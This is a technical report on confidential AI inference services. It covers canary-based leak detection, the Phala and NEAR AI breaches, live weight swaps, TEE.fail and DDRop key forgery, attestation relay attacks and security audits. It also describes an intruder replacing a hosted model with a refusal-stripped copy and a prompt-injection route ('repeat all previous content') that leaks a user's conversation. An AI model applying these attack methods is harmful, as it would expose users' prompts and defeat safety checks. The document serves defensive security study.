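If a provider closes all of these gaps, so that the measurement covers every file and setting that can affect an answer, the client knows exactly which software it has reached. That software may still contain a flaw that lets an intruder in, or a setting that permits something the provider says it forbids. The attestation will be accurate in either case. People who rely on the client's check also rely on whoever reviewed the code beforehand to catch such problems. Their critics think somebody also has to keep examining the service while it runs. The critics gained two new examples in November 2026, when Phala and NEAR AI, which both sell attested inference, each disclosed that an intruder had been able to read customers' requests.

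### Two million prompts with bait in them

A test that didn't involve attestation revealed the Phala breach. Researchers at the security company Dragos planted bait in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services over several months. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that they found three breached providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that had been ignored.

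Each prompt contained a unique web address and canary credentials, which are fake login keys for Amazon's cloud, tied to an empty account. No honest reader has a reason to try such a key, so a login attempt shows that somebody has taken the prompt, and the key identifies which prompt it was.

A Chinese-language article from the news site anoni.net, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), gives more details. All three providers learned of their breaches from the researchers. One lost every request that Dragos sent it during a few short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, which does little to stop a thief from copying requests as they arrive.

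A visit to a planted address could come from a provider's own monitoring rather than a break-in. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, acknowledged on 24 November that its security monitoring had saved web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and had automatically opened some of them. In a case Kang cites from outside the study, the software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract promising ZDR.

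OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosts, acted on Dragos's findings. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced on 22 November that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. Some of the 125 lost eligibility only as a precaution, without a proven violation. OpenRouter requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring any of them, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing.

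OpenRouter didn't name the three providers. According to Miller, they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. These may not be the same three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter also links to a notice about prompts leaked in June and July from Together AI, which isn't on Miller's list.

Phala, one of the three companies on the list, runs models only in TEEs. Miller points out that hosts using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, so one in three is far more than their share. Three companies are too few to show that such hosts are worse than others, but Phala's presence on the list is evidence that buying from an attested host isn't enough to keep prompts safe.

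An outsider can plant canaries without the host's permission. But canaries can't detect a thief who reads a prompt and ignores the bait, and they don't reveal which model answered.

### Phala's development images

Outsiders had objected to Phala's settings long before November. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that the models Phala itself ran for its gateway, RedPill, started from development images of the operating system. These images include a remote login program, looser debugging settings and extra tools for engineers building a service. Production images leave these out. Together with the login key that Phala's startup script installed, the development image let the operator log in as administrator.

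The attestation disclosed all of this accurately. The registry's table included two of these models, and both passed its checks on the nonce, Intel's signature, the connection key, the GPU and the hash of the configuration. Those checks don't cover whether a login key belongs on a machine that is supposed to keep its operator out. To catch that, someone had to read the script and compare it with the promise. An administrator could also restart the model server with other weights, which would break the promise of model identity.

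A client could have refused to connect to any development image, but according to the registry, no client-side check could close the login route itself. Only Phala could do that, by switching to the production image. The registry's finding, dated 5 May, was that the company had not yet switched, and there is no known public confirmation that it has done so since.

Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) describes a related confusion from earlier in the year. Rahul Saxena, an independent researcher, had found flaws in the verification tools of dstack, on which Phala's service is built. The verifier showed whether a machine's security patches were out of date or revoked, but it didn't reject the machine. The developers made rejection the default and began phasing out a yes-or-no field called "is_valid", so that users would have to decide explicitly what to accept. A login key raises the same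 issue, but the check is harder to automate because a valid signature can cover a configuration that no customer would want.

The server that the attacker breached in November was running in what Miller calls a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed a way through Phala's outer defences and found one in a monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases of production traffic passing through software left in a development mode. Neither Miller nor Kang says that the attacker used the login route from May, and the bypass may have been a separate mistake.

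Kang reports that the attacker could read inference requests while the TEE hardware worked as designed. Miller thinks a TEE "only helps if it's used" and that proper use should have stopped this attack.

Whether a client could have noticed the bypass depends on where it was set. If the measurement covered that setting, a client that knew the production values would have refused to connect. If the bypass instead let requests leave the protected path at a later point, the client could have received a valid attestation report for one machine while another exposed its prompt.

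Many of the affected customers probably had no chance to check Phala's machine. OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, until it stopped sending any after 11 November. Customers who use an aggregator connect to the aggregator rather than the provider, so only OpenRouter could have checked the machine before sending it those prompts. According to Dragos, every company along the route can see the full prompt and answer.

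A different incident in June shows where the client's check is more useful. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used a permissions flaw in Phala's cloud management interface to change other people's protected virtual machines. Phala reversed the changes. If an attacker changes a machine's measured software or settings in this way, its measurement also changes, and a client that accepts only the old value will stop sending it data.

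### The password that NEAR AI never set

NEAR AI's breach is the clearer test of attestation because the flaw was in code that the company had measured and published. Its servers run SGLang, an open-source program that runs AI models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an attacker exploited a vulnerability in SGLang to run code on one inference server, and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure.

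Miller traces the flaw to SGLang's weight-update route, an address where the running server accepts new weights. The server rebuilt the data it received into program objects in a way that could also run code hidden in that data, a type of flaw called unsafe deserialization. Orca Security had found several other flaws of this type in SGLang and reported them through CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. No public information links those flaws to the NEAR AI attack, but unsafe deserialization was a known weakness of SGLang.

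SGLang's developers intended the route to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's configurations never set one. The company relied on its own proxy to block outside requests to the route, and a second flaw, in that proxy, let one through. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November.

NEAR AI says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. It doesn't say that the intruder recorded any, and the confirmed thefts were from other systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, which ran on an older deployment outside the TEE. Logs also exposed the keys that two customers used to access the service. The intruder used a flaw in the TEE-protected machine, which customers tend to think of as the safest part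 of the system, to reach data that the TEE had never protected.

A client's check could not have revealed the intrusion. The server had loaded exactly the software that NEAR AI published, and the attacker's code arrived after the measurement. NEAR AI accepts the general point, writing that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

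The missing password, however, was visible to anyone who read the public configuration and knew what SGLang expected. Reviewers at teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had noted it in August. A configuration's hash is equally valid with or without a password, so no client would have flagged the omission unless someone had written a rule to check for it.

The client's check becomes useful again once a fix exists, because the repaired software has a new measurement and clients can refuse the old one. But someone has to update the clients' lists of accepted measurements quickly. A client such as hermes-agent, which rejects any change until a reviewer approves it, would at first reject the repaired servers and accept any still running the flawed version.

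### Weights that change after launch

Even if SGLang's developers repair the route completely, it will remain a problem for model identity because its purpose is to load new weights into a running server without restarting it. This is useful during training, when weights change often, but in a hosted service it lets the model change after the client's evidence is fixed.

Suppose that the launch measurement includes a hash of the weights, as Tinfoil's does. It can then be written as

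*m* = H(code, settings, h(*W*₀))

where *W*₀ is the set of weights that the server loads at startup, h(*W*₀) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function that produces the measurement. If the server later replaces *W*₀ with other weights, *W*₁, nothing inside the brackets changes, because the third item still describes the original set. A client can then send a fresh nonce and get a fresh signature over *m*, and the report will be true. But the answer will come from *W*₁.

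Modelwrap wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only weights that the server reads from disk, and weights that arrive over the network can go straight into the GPU's memory. Changing the weights doesn't require a break-in either. During busy hours, a provider whose measured software includes an update route could load a copy that costs less to run, then restore the original at night, and every client would connect as usual.

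The simplest remedy is to leave the route out of the measured software, or to disable it in the measured settings. A provider that needs live updates could have the measured code accept only weights whose hash appears in those settings. Alternatively, the server could record each update in a register that the hardware includes in later attestations:

*r*ₙₑ𝓌 = H(*r*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ h(*W*₁))

Intel's TEEs have registers of this kind. Software can add to them after startup but cannot restore their earlier values, so a client that asked for new evidence would see that the weights had changed. A client that reused a cached result would miss the change until the result expired.

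All of these remedies depend on the server's code running as written. An intruder who can run code inside the server, as was possible with NEAR AI's, may be able to overwrite the weights in memory without using the update route or recording anything.

No public report shows an attested server switching from its launch weights in this way. NEAR AI's report doesn't mention the weights. The attacker it describes entered through a feature designed to replace them and presumably could have done so, but there is no evidence of an attempt.

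An intruder did replace a hosted model elsewhere on the same weekend. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the intruder swapped one deployment of that model for an "abliterated" copy, meaning one altered so that it rarely or never refuses a request. The copy answered customers for 53 hours. Prime Intellect tested both versions on 653 harmful requests from three collections. The genuine model refused 600 and the copy refused three. The copy did as well as the original on two benchmarks of ability.

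The notice doesn't mention a TEE, an attestation or a live update. It is evidence that outsiders substitute models, which most discussions treat as something a host does to save money, but it doesn't show whether an attested server would have resisted. If the intruder restarted the server with different files, a fingerprint of the weights in the measured settings should have blocked the substitution or exposed it to clients. If the intruder changed the weights in memory, that fingerprint would have made no difference.

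Testing the answers could have caught the swap in either case, but only with suitable prompts. Ordinary ability benchmarks would have shown nothing wrong. An auditor who sent a few dozen harmful requests every day would have had two or three chances to notice the swap within those 53 hours, and the difference was large enough for a single batch to reveal it.

### Proving what a program cannot do

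People found the login key and the missing password through manual review, which is slow and error-prone. Kang's group wants to replace some of that review with formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check software. Such a proof covers every run that fits its assumptions, while a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. DeepProve generates proofs of individual answers, but with formal verification a provider needs a proof only for each version of the program.

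The group's project, Confine, which Kang described in December 2026, consists of two designs. Verity, the prototype that runs Qwen3-0.6B, is a service built from the start to be provable. In symbols, its central property is that, if *x* is the request, *M* the approved model, and *s* and *s*′ any two states in which earlier customers might have left the server's memory, then

*F*(*x*, *M*, *s*) = *F*(*x*, *M*, *s*′)

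where *F* is the response. Ordinary memory checks don't guarantee this. A model server keeps intermediate results in a cache while it writes an answer, and it may reuse the same memory for the next customer. In Kang's example, entries left over from Alice's request about her medical records could affect the answer that Bob gets, even though the program never reads outside the memory it is allowed to use.

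That property alone wouldn't keep a prompt private, because a server could answer correctly and still log the prompt. Verity therefore includes further proofs, including one that the response returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Others cover how the service starts its worker programs and reuses private memory.

Bastion, the second design, uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. Andrej Karpathy published llama2.c in 2023 as a single file of about 700 lines that runs Llama 2 models. The group worked with the company Intrinsic Technologies to prove that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one designated private pipe, a channel to another program. It therefore cannot save prompts to a log file, but the program that reads from the pipe still has to be trustworthy.

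The two designs differ on model identity. Verity's theorem specifies an approved model, so a server that silently used other weights would violate it. Bastion's theorem holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout, including the genuine model, a fine-tuned version or a file of random numbers. A customer who wanted to know which one had answered would still need a fingerprint of the weights.

Both are a long way from production serving. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Mei and colleagues found offered at 21 endpoints, has 45 times as many weights as Verity's model. The size of the serving software is probably a greater obstacle. llama2.c handles one request at a time on an ordinary processor, whereas servers such as vLLM and SGLang process many customers' requests together on GPUs and have far more code. A proof would also have to cover or exclude each of their additional features, such as live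 weight updates. The group may be able to extend its methods to such programs, but so far it has proved properties of software that no large host would use.

Such proofs would have helped more with some of the 2026 incidents than with others. A proof that covered NEAR AI's model server and its proxy could have ruled out a request that ran code. For Phala's development images, a proof about the model server would have helped little, because an administrator who can log in to the machine can read the server's memory or replace the program. The proof would also have had to cover the operating system's settings, or else assume that nobody could log in, which a reviewer would have had to check by reading the startup script.

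## Can the hardware signature and the attested connection be trusted?

Even if the software has been carefully reviewed or proved correct, the customer's only evidence that a machine is running it is a report signed by a chip. That report is convincing only if the chip alone holds the signing key and the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 how each condition can fail. A client can carry out all its checks correctly and still accept a report that was forged or borrowed from another machine.

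### TEE.fail and DDRop

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained the key that an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestations. They had physical access to the server and controlled its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The machine had all its security updates, so a client that refuses outdated firmware would have accepted it. With the key, the researchers could sign reports containing any measurement they liked, on any computer, even one without a TEE.

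The researchers tried this on applications that use dstack, the framework behind Phala's service and Venice's gateway. One of them, a chat interface for a language model, passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. For the GPU, the researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Measured software on the CPU would normally have to confirm that the GPU was in the same computer, but the CPU's evidence was forged.

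A host could use such a key to get around Modelwrap by copying the measurement that Tinfoil publishes for Gemma 4 31B into a forged report and running a smaller model. The client would find the expected measurement, and with it the right root hash, even though no machine had checked any weights.

According to Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and to Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a program's private key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. This is a narrower result than forging attestations, but an attacker who extracted a server's connection key this way could impersonate the server.

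Neither company plans to fix the problem. Intel repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. This position is reasonable for a data centre whose operator guards the machines, but it fits badly with services that advertise TEEs as a way to avoid trusting the operator.

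A second attack, made public in September 2026, costs even less. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts for a small device that an attacker can install in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software. The device works because the processors in Intel's and AMD's servers can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is current.

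On Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines, DDRop can make the hardware sign a false measurement. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing any software, and the processor reports it as a trusted one. TDX has an optional stronger mode that keeps the attacker from reading other customers' machines, but it doesn't prevent this forgery. Only the forgery matters for model substitution, because a dishonest host would start its own machines anyway.

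### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

An attacker may not need to forge an attestation report if a genuine one from one machine can make a client trust another. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally identifies a server by a certificate for its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses designs that replace that certificate with attestation evidence. The client then knows what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine with the same software. Diversion alone wouldn't change the model, since the other machine would load the same measured weights, but it becomes dangerous if the attacker has already broken into that machine.

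Relaying is a separate problem, though SC Media treated the two as one. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from a genuine machine but is connected to the attacker's. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of preventing this when the evidence arrives during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relaying. Four put a single value in the report: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate nonce for the attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values.

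The most widely used combination is an attestation nonce and a public key. The researchers found it in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI (a Confidential Computing Consortium project) and the updated specification for Meta's AI service. OpenPcc's client checks the same two values, so it would presumably have the same problem if someone stole the private key.

MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-33697, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the connection's private key from the TEE, through physical access or a leak such as a side channel. Sardar and colleagues add that a key might also be guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A relay attack therefore doesn't always require physical access,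 but network access alone is not enough.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the failure to timing. The server sends its evidence before the keys that will encrypt the customer's data exist, so the evidence can't be tied to them. Attesting after the handshake avoids this. An attacker in the middle has separate encrypted sessions with the client and the genuine machine, each with different keys. If the machine signs a value derived from its own session, the client can see that the value doesn't match the client's session. The second signed statement that sol pbc's client requires works in a similar way.

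Van Lare, an executive at the security company Anjuna, prefers the method Anjuna sells, which attests each TEE and then gives it a secret for opening connections. This method suits connections between a gateway and a model machine, but an attacker with a forged attestation would also receive the secret.

### Repairs since the disclosure

Cocos AI accepted the finding in its *TLS and TEEs*. Its developers later announced a redesign in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic. The redesign ties the evidence more closely to the session and reaches what they call Level 2. Sardar and colleagues reserve Level 3 for evidence tied to the keys that encrypt application data, such as prompts, and doubt that attestation during the handshake alone can reach it. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two advisories about critical flaws in its checks. One flaw let a client accept AMD evidence with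 an empty binding field.

Privasys, another affected vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists another critical flaw in Privasys's software in October, under the general category of failing to check where data comes from. The evidence on Contrast conflicts. The title of OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix, but Sardar and colleagues, writing the same month, still counted Contrast as vulnerable. They also counted Meta's AI service as vulnerable and listed no advisory from Meta.

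The researchers count 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, but there are fewer separate flaws because three of the entries describe the same problem at Cocos AI. The highest-rated entry concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which is serious for model identity but isn't a relay attack.

Standards work is still under way. One IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July, after the findings. A successor adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say this may work but makes the first attestation pointless. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a future standard should achieve. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to ensure that the attested machine is the one that receives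 the client's data, without changing existing TLS services.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead establishes which organisation owns the machine. It assumes that an attacker can steal the connection key only by physical means. If so, a customer who knows that the machine belongs to a well-guarded operator faces little risk from relaying or diversion. That assumption seems too generous, given Sardar and colleagues' point about weak random numbers.

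### Proving where a machine stands

Ordinary attestations contain nothing about a machine's location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, propose adding "Proof of Cloud", by which they mean cryptographic evidence that the machine belongs to an identifiable data-centre operator. They compare two designs. (Both authors are affiliated with Flashbots, which developed one of them.)

In Intel's design, Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator records an identifier for each machine it installs and signs an endorsement stating that the machine is in its inventory. The hardware puts the same identifier in every attestation, and the client checks that it matches the one in the endorsement. Resetting the TEE to factory settings produces a new identifier, so the operator can cancel an endorsement if it suspects someone has stolen a key.

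Flashbots' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a second security chip under the infrastructure owner's authority and checks its measurements against the TEE's. It also covers the host's software, including the hypervisor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think Intel's simpler design may be enough where one company, or several bound by contract, runs the whole stack. They recommend the fuller check where the parties don't trust one another.

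A separate project, confusingly also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry for operators that won't sign such statements. People visit the machines and confirm who controls them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a TEE-based blockchain, describes this project as early. Its planned public log couldn't yet be searched, and checking every processor by hand doesn't scale. The engineer's comparison of hosts, from the first half of 2026, shows how uneven the evidence was:

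| Host | Evidence of who holds the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate chain from Microsoft | The hardware measures Microsoft's own intermediate software, which outsiders can't match to its source |
| Amazon's Nitro | Amazon's signature, in the attestation itself | No encrypted memory, so the customer relies on Amazon throughout |
| Google Cloud's ordinary protected machines | None | Someone at home could run Google's published firmware and get a report that looks the same |
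| OVH and similar hosts | None | As for Google, with less well-known operators |
| Phala Cloud | Witnesses from the Proof of Cloud project | Phala is one of the companies behind the project |

Google was reportedly working on linking its attestations to its own machines. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware it uses has a similar purpose.

Evidence of ownership makes it much harder to run a forged service from a garage, but the customer has to trust more people. A customer who relies on a cloud operator's certificate has to trust the operator's guards, staff and inventory, while one who relies on a registry has to trust the witnesses and assume that nothing has changed since their visit. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building and keep using it until the endorsement expired.

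### Renting from a large cloud or owning the rack

The risk of a physical attack depends on who hosts the machine. Suppose an AI company rents protected machines from a large, honest cloud operator. The AI company has a motive to substitute a cheaper model, but it can't open the servers. The cloud operator has physical access but would gain little from changing its tenant's model. To forge a report, the AI company would have to bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery. A customer with good evidence that the machine is in the operator's data center can therefore reasonably rely on its signature, apart from the risk of insiders and of governments that compel access.

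If the AI company or an unknown host owns the machines, the party that would save money by cheating can also install a $159 device. That party's endorsement doesn't help, because it confirms only that the party owns the hardware. Intel's design lets any hosting company sign for its own machines, so each client still needs a list of signers it trusts.

An on-site audit could reduce this risk. Inspectors could look for devices, review who entered the building and confirm that every endorsed machine is still there. They would also need to examine subcontractors, including guards like those EY left out of its report on Apple. An inspector might find DDRop's device because it has to be in the server to work. But a key stolen with TEE.fail's method remains useful after the equipment is removed, so an inspection a month later might find nothing.

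If a host forges its attestations on machines that no inspector has seen, only tests of the outputs or of the computation could reveal a substituted model. The IMMACULATE prototype wouldn't help, though, because a host with a stolen Intel key could forge the prototype's proofs too.

Customers can also send the same prompt to several independent hosts and compare the answers, allowing for harmless differences. If each of *N* hosts is dishonest with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that no honest host is available for comparison is *p*ᴺ. But every host also sees the prompt, and the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is

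1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With three hosts and *p* = 5%, the first probability is about 0.01% and the second about 14%. The method protects model identity but weakens confidentiality.

Some failures would probably escape both kinds of audit. A host that stole a key before the inspectors' first visit could serve an 8-bit copy of the right model to a small share of customers, too few for output tests to detect. An intruder with a stolen connection key could read each prompt, pass it to the genuine machine and return the genuine answer. Inspectors would find nothing in the rack and testers would find the right model, so the theft might be discovered only if the intruder tried to use something from a prompt, such as one of Dragos's fake login keys.

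## What audits and public checking tools have caught and missed

Few of the failures made public so far required an attacker to steal a key or install a device in the server rack. Most were ordinary mistakes, such as a missing password or a development image left running, that an outsider could have found by reading the right file. Whether outsiders did find them, and how soon, partly determines what customers should demand. If audits mostly repeat what a client can check, or describe software that nobody runs any more, requiring them would add cost with little benefit.

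### A hundred person-days at Google

Google's Private AI Compute runs AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the service that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants, working remotely, spent 100 person-days on the project: 21 on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography of the connections, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the service or the AMD-based platform that provides the TEEs.

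In this design the phone doesn't judge the server's hardware report itself. Its software comes with a fixed public key, and Google holds the matching private key in Keystore, a system that uses keys on behalf of other machines. The checking then happens inside Google:

1. The server that receives the phone's request sends its attestation to Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network.
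2. Borg Prime verifies the attestation and gives the server a signed token, valid for a limited time.
3. Keystore checks the token and only then decrypts data for the server.
4. Servers further along identify themselves to one another with tokens from Borg Prime.

This protects users well against a rogue administrator, because Google runs Borg Prime and Keystore under separate procedures that no single insider should be able to defeat. The consultants conclude that user data could still reach outsiders, but only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for instance by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a server that copies prompts out. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the prompts.

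That argument is convincing about Google's power, but less convincing about whether Google could use it in secret. Apple also designs chips, but its devices reject any server whose measurement is missing from a public log, so Apple couldn't change the software without leaving a public trace. Google also publishes hashes of its server programs, but its phones rely on Borg Prime to do the verification. The consultants dismissed another remedy, splitting each request among several companies, as infeasible, but within a year Gupta, Katz and Miers had published an efficient two-server method for open-weight models.

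The review produced 11 findings: three of medium risk, four low and four informational. None concerns which model answers a prompt. The most notable finding for privacy was that an insider might work out who sent a prompt by matching when a user's phone requests access with when the prompt reaches the model. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult. Two other findings were flaws that would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory.

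The consultants also made a remark that didn't count as a finding but is more relevant here. The open-source library that sets up the encrypted connections had a function to check that an attestation belongs to the current session, and they found that it reported success even if no attestation had succeeded. They didn't expect this in normal use, but they called the function fragile and suggested that it report failure instead.

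Even with Google's help, the consultants couldn't see everything. They lacked permission to inspect the crash settings, so Google showed them over a shared screen that three programs left no memory dump after crashing. They only lightly reviewed more than 370 links to other Google services. They also weren't sure that Google's log of approved programs covered every configuration file that affects security. Only Google and auditors it gives internal access could use that log to verify what was running. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and the programs.

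### Under three weeks on dstack

zkSecurity's 2025 audit was much smaller but covers software that more services depend on. Two consultants examined dstack, which underlies the services of Phala and NEAR AI and therefore Venice's encrypted tier, from 26 May to 13 June. They reviewed the programs that attest a machine and secure its connections, as well as the recipes for building its operating system. They reported 14 findings, one of them high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational.

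The high-severity finding was that dstack had built its firmware in a configuration that trusts the host's virtual-machine software, which a TEE is meant to exclude. The developers switched to the stricter configuration.

Another finding was that a dstack configuration could name a container by a label such as "latest" instead of by its hash. Anyone with access to the container store could point that label to a different program, perhaps one that loads a smaller model, and the attestation would look the same after the next restart. The developers agreed to tell users that production services must name containers by hash.

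Several of these problems reappeared in services built on dstack, as the registry and Bednar found in 2026:

| Finding in June 2025 | Developers' response | What reviewers found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The production image contains login programs and an agent that could let the host run commands | Removed the agent and hardened the image | Phala's own models and Venice's gateway ran development images |
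| Labels can point to different containers over time | Told users to name containers by hash | Phala's key service still used changeable labels in May |
| The host can read program logs by default | Planned to turn this off in production images | Venice's gateway allowed public logs in August |
| The host can replace the values of permitted settings | Added documentation and planned a launch token | Phala's startup script took a login key from a permitted setting |

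The two parts of the last row are more serious together than either is alone. zkSecurity pointed out that dstack encrypts these settings with a public key that anyone can obtain, so whoever controls the host can write new values. If a startup script then installs whatever login key it finds there, that person could presumably have supplied their own key, unless Phala had added further protection.

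The repairs made dstack's production image safer, but they did not help a service that ran the development image, and a framework's auditors cannot control how other people deploy it.

zkSecurity was frank about the limits of its work, calling the audit a "solid entry point". It recommended separate audits of the key service, which issues keys to the TEEs, and of dcap-qvl, the library that verifies Intel's reports. In May 2026 the registry still listed the key service as having no third-party review. After Rahul Saxena reported flaws in dstack's verification tools that year, Phala told users of dcap-qvl to install the latest version. The audit didn't cover model servers or the proxies in front of them either, and NEAR AI's attacker came in through both.

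Phala's *Security Audit Report*, a page of its documentation, describes the same three-week review as a "comprehensive" audit that "independently validated" the security of Phala Cloud. That description is generous, since the review left out the key service. According to Miller, it is the only professional audit of this software, and he knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers the software.

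### The open door at NEAR AI

Volunteers have done some of the checking. The most persistent are at teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI. They have published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. According to Miller, they came close to preventing the November attack. In August they noted that the control routes of the model server, SGLang, required no password. In September they added that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those routes from outside requests.

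On its page about the incident, teemoon concedes that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" steps that the attacker used, the unsafe weight-update route and the flaw in the proxy.

Counting this as a miss seems too harsh. By September the reviews had established that a single program was protecting the server. An administrator's password would have added a second barrier, whether or not anyone knew how to get past the first, but NEAR AI still hadn't set one in November. Reviewers can publish a warning like this, but only the provider can change the configuration. A client developer could put some pressure on the provider by making the client refuse an image while a warning about it remains open, though customers might then have no service for weeks.

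From August, Intel also appraised NEAR AI's attestations. NEAR AI described this as an arrangement in which "the operator runs the workload, an independent authority verifies it". Intel's service doesn't look for bugs in SGLang, and no independent party had been asked whether the code was safe. In November, NEAR AI reported that an intruder had got in despite the appraisal.

### The key that travelled outside the encryption

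Venice's *TEE E2EE models*, the company's guide to its encrypted tier, promises that prompts leave the customer's device encrypted and that "only the TEE can decrypt them". In November 2026 the security researcher KTibow reported a way around this protection that starts with the model's answer.

The client encrypts the prompt with the TEE's attested key and sends its own public key for the TEE to encrypt the answer with. In the format Venice uses, the client's key travels in a header outside the encryption. NEAR AI designed the format, and Phala kept it to support older clients. Venice's server rewrites the header on every request, so an insider or intruder there could substitute a different key, and the TEE would then encrypt the answer for the wrong person. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to "repeat all previous content", in which case the answer would also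 contain the customer's side of the conversation.

None of this affects the attestation, because the signed report covers the key that protects the prompt, and nothing comparable covers the key that protects the reply. The customer may also be unable to tell which model answered. Someone who can intercept answers could have a cheaper model write new ones and encrypt them with the customer's real key, which is public. A client that checks the TEE's signature on each response should notice, but one that checks only the machine's attestation probably would not.

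Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had examined the same code and missed the flaw. Bednar, who posts on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026), summarised his audit there in August and concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts". His list of six weaknesses is careful and, as far as anyone has shown, correct. It includes the possible login key, the gateway's lax checks and the risk that evidence about the next machine might not be recent. All six weaknesses concern the machines that handle the prompt on its way in, and none concerns the reply.

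If the four reviews had been independent and each had an even chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only one time in 16 (½⁴). But they probably weren't independent, because they started from the same code and, quite possibly, the same idea of where a TEE service goes wrong. Bednar also used two AI models, Qwen 3.8-Max for the work and Claude Opus 5 to verify the results, and still missed the flaw. A fifth reviewer with the same checklist might have been less useful than one who had never read it.

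Bednar excluded the weights from the audit, reasoning that a swapped model gives worse answers but leaks nothing. That is a sensible boundary for an audit of confidentiality, but it means a customer worried about model substitution can't take much comfort from the number of people who have reviewed Venice.

### What Miller's registry tests every day

All of these reviews took people days or weeks. The registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, automates part of the work. Every day a script asks each service for attestation evidence and tests up to seven things:

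- The evidence contains the fresh nonce that the script sent.
- Intel's signature on the CPU report is valid.
- The report covers the service's encryption key.
- The GPU has valid evidence of its own.
- The key matches the address under which the service signs.
- The report covers the hash of the machine's configuration.
- Any machine behind a gateway has valid evidence too.

The script saves each day's results in a dated public file, and anyone can run the same probes. Bednar said in August that the script covered roughly twenty providers.

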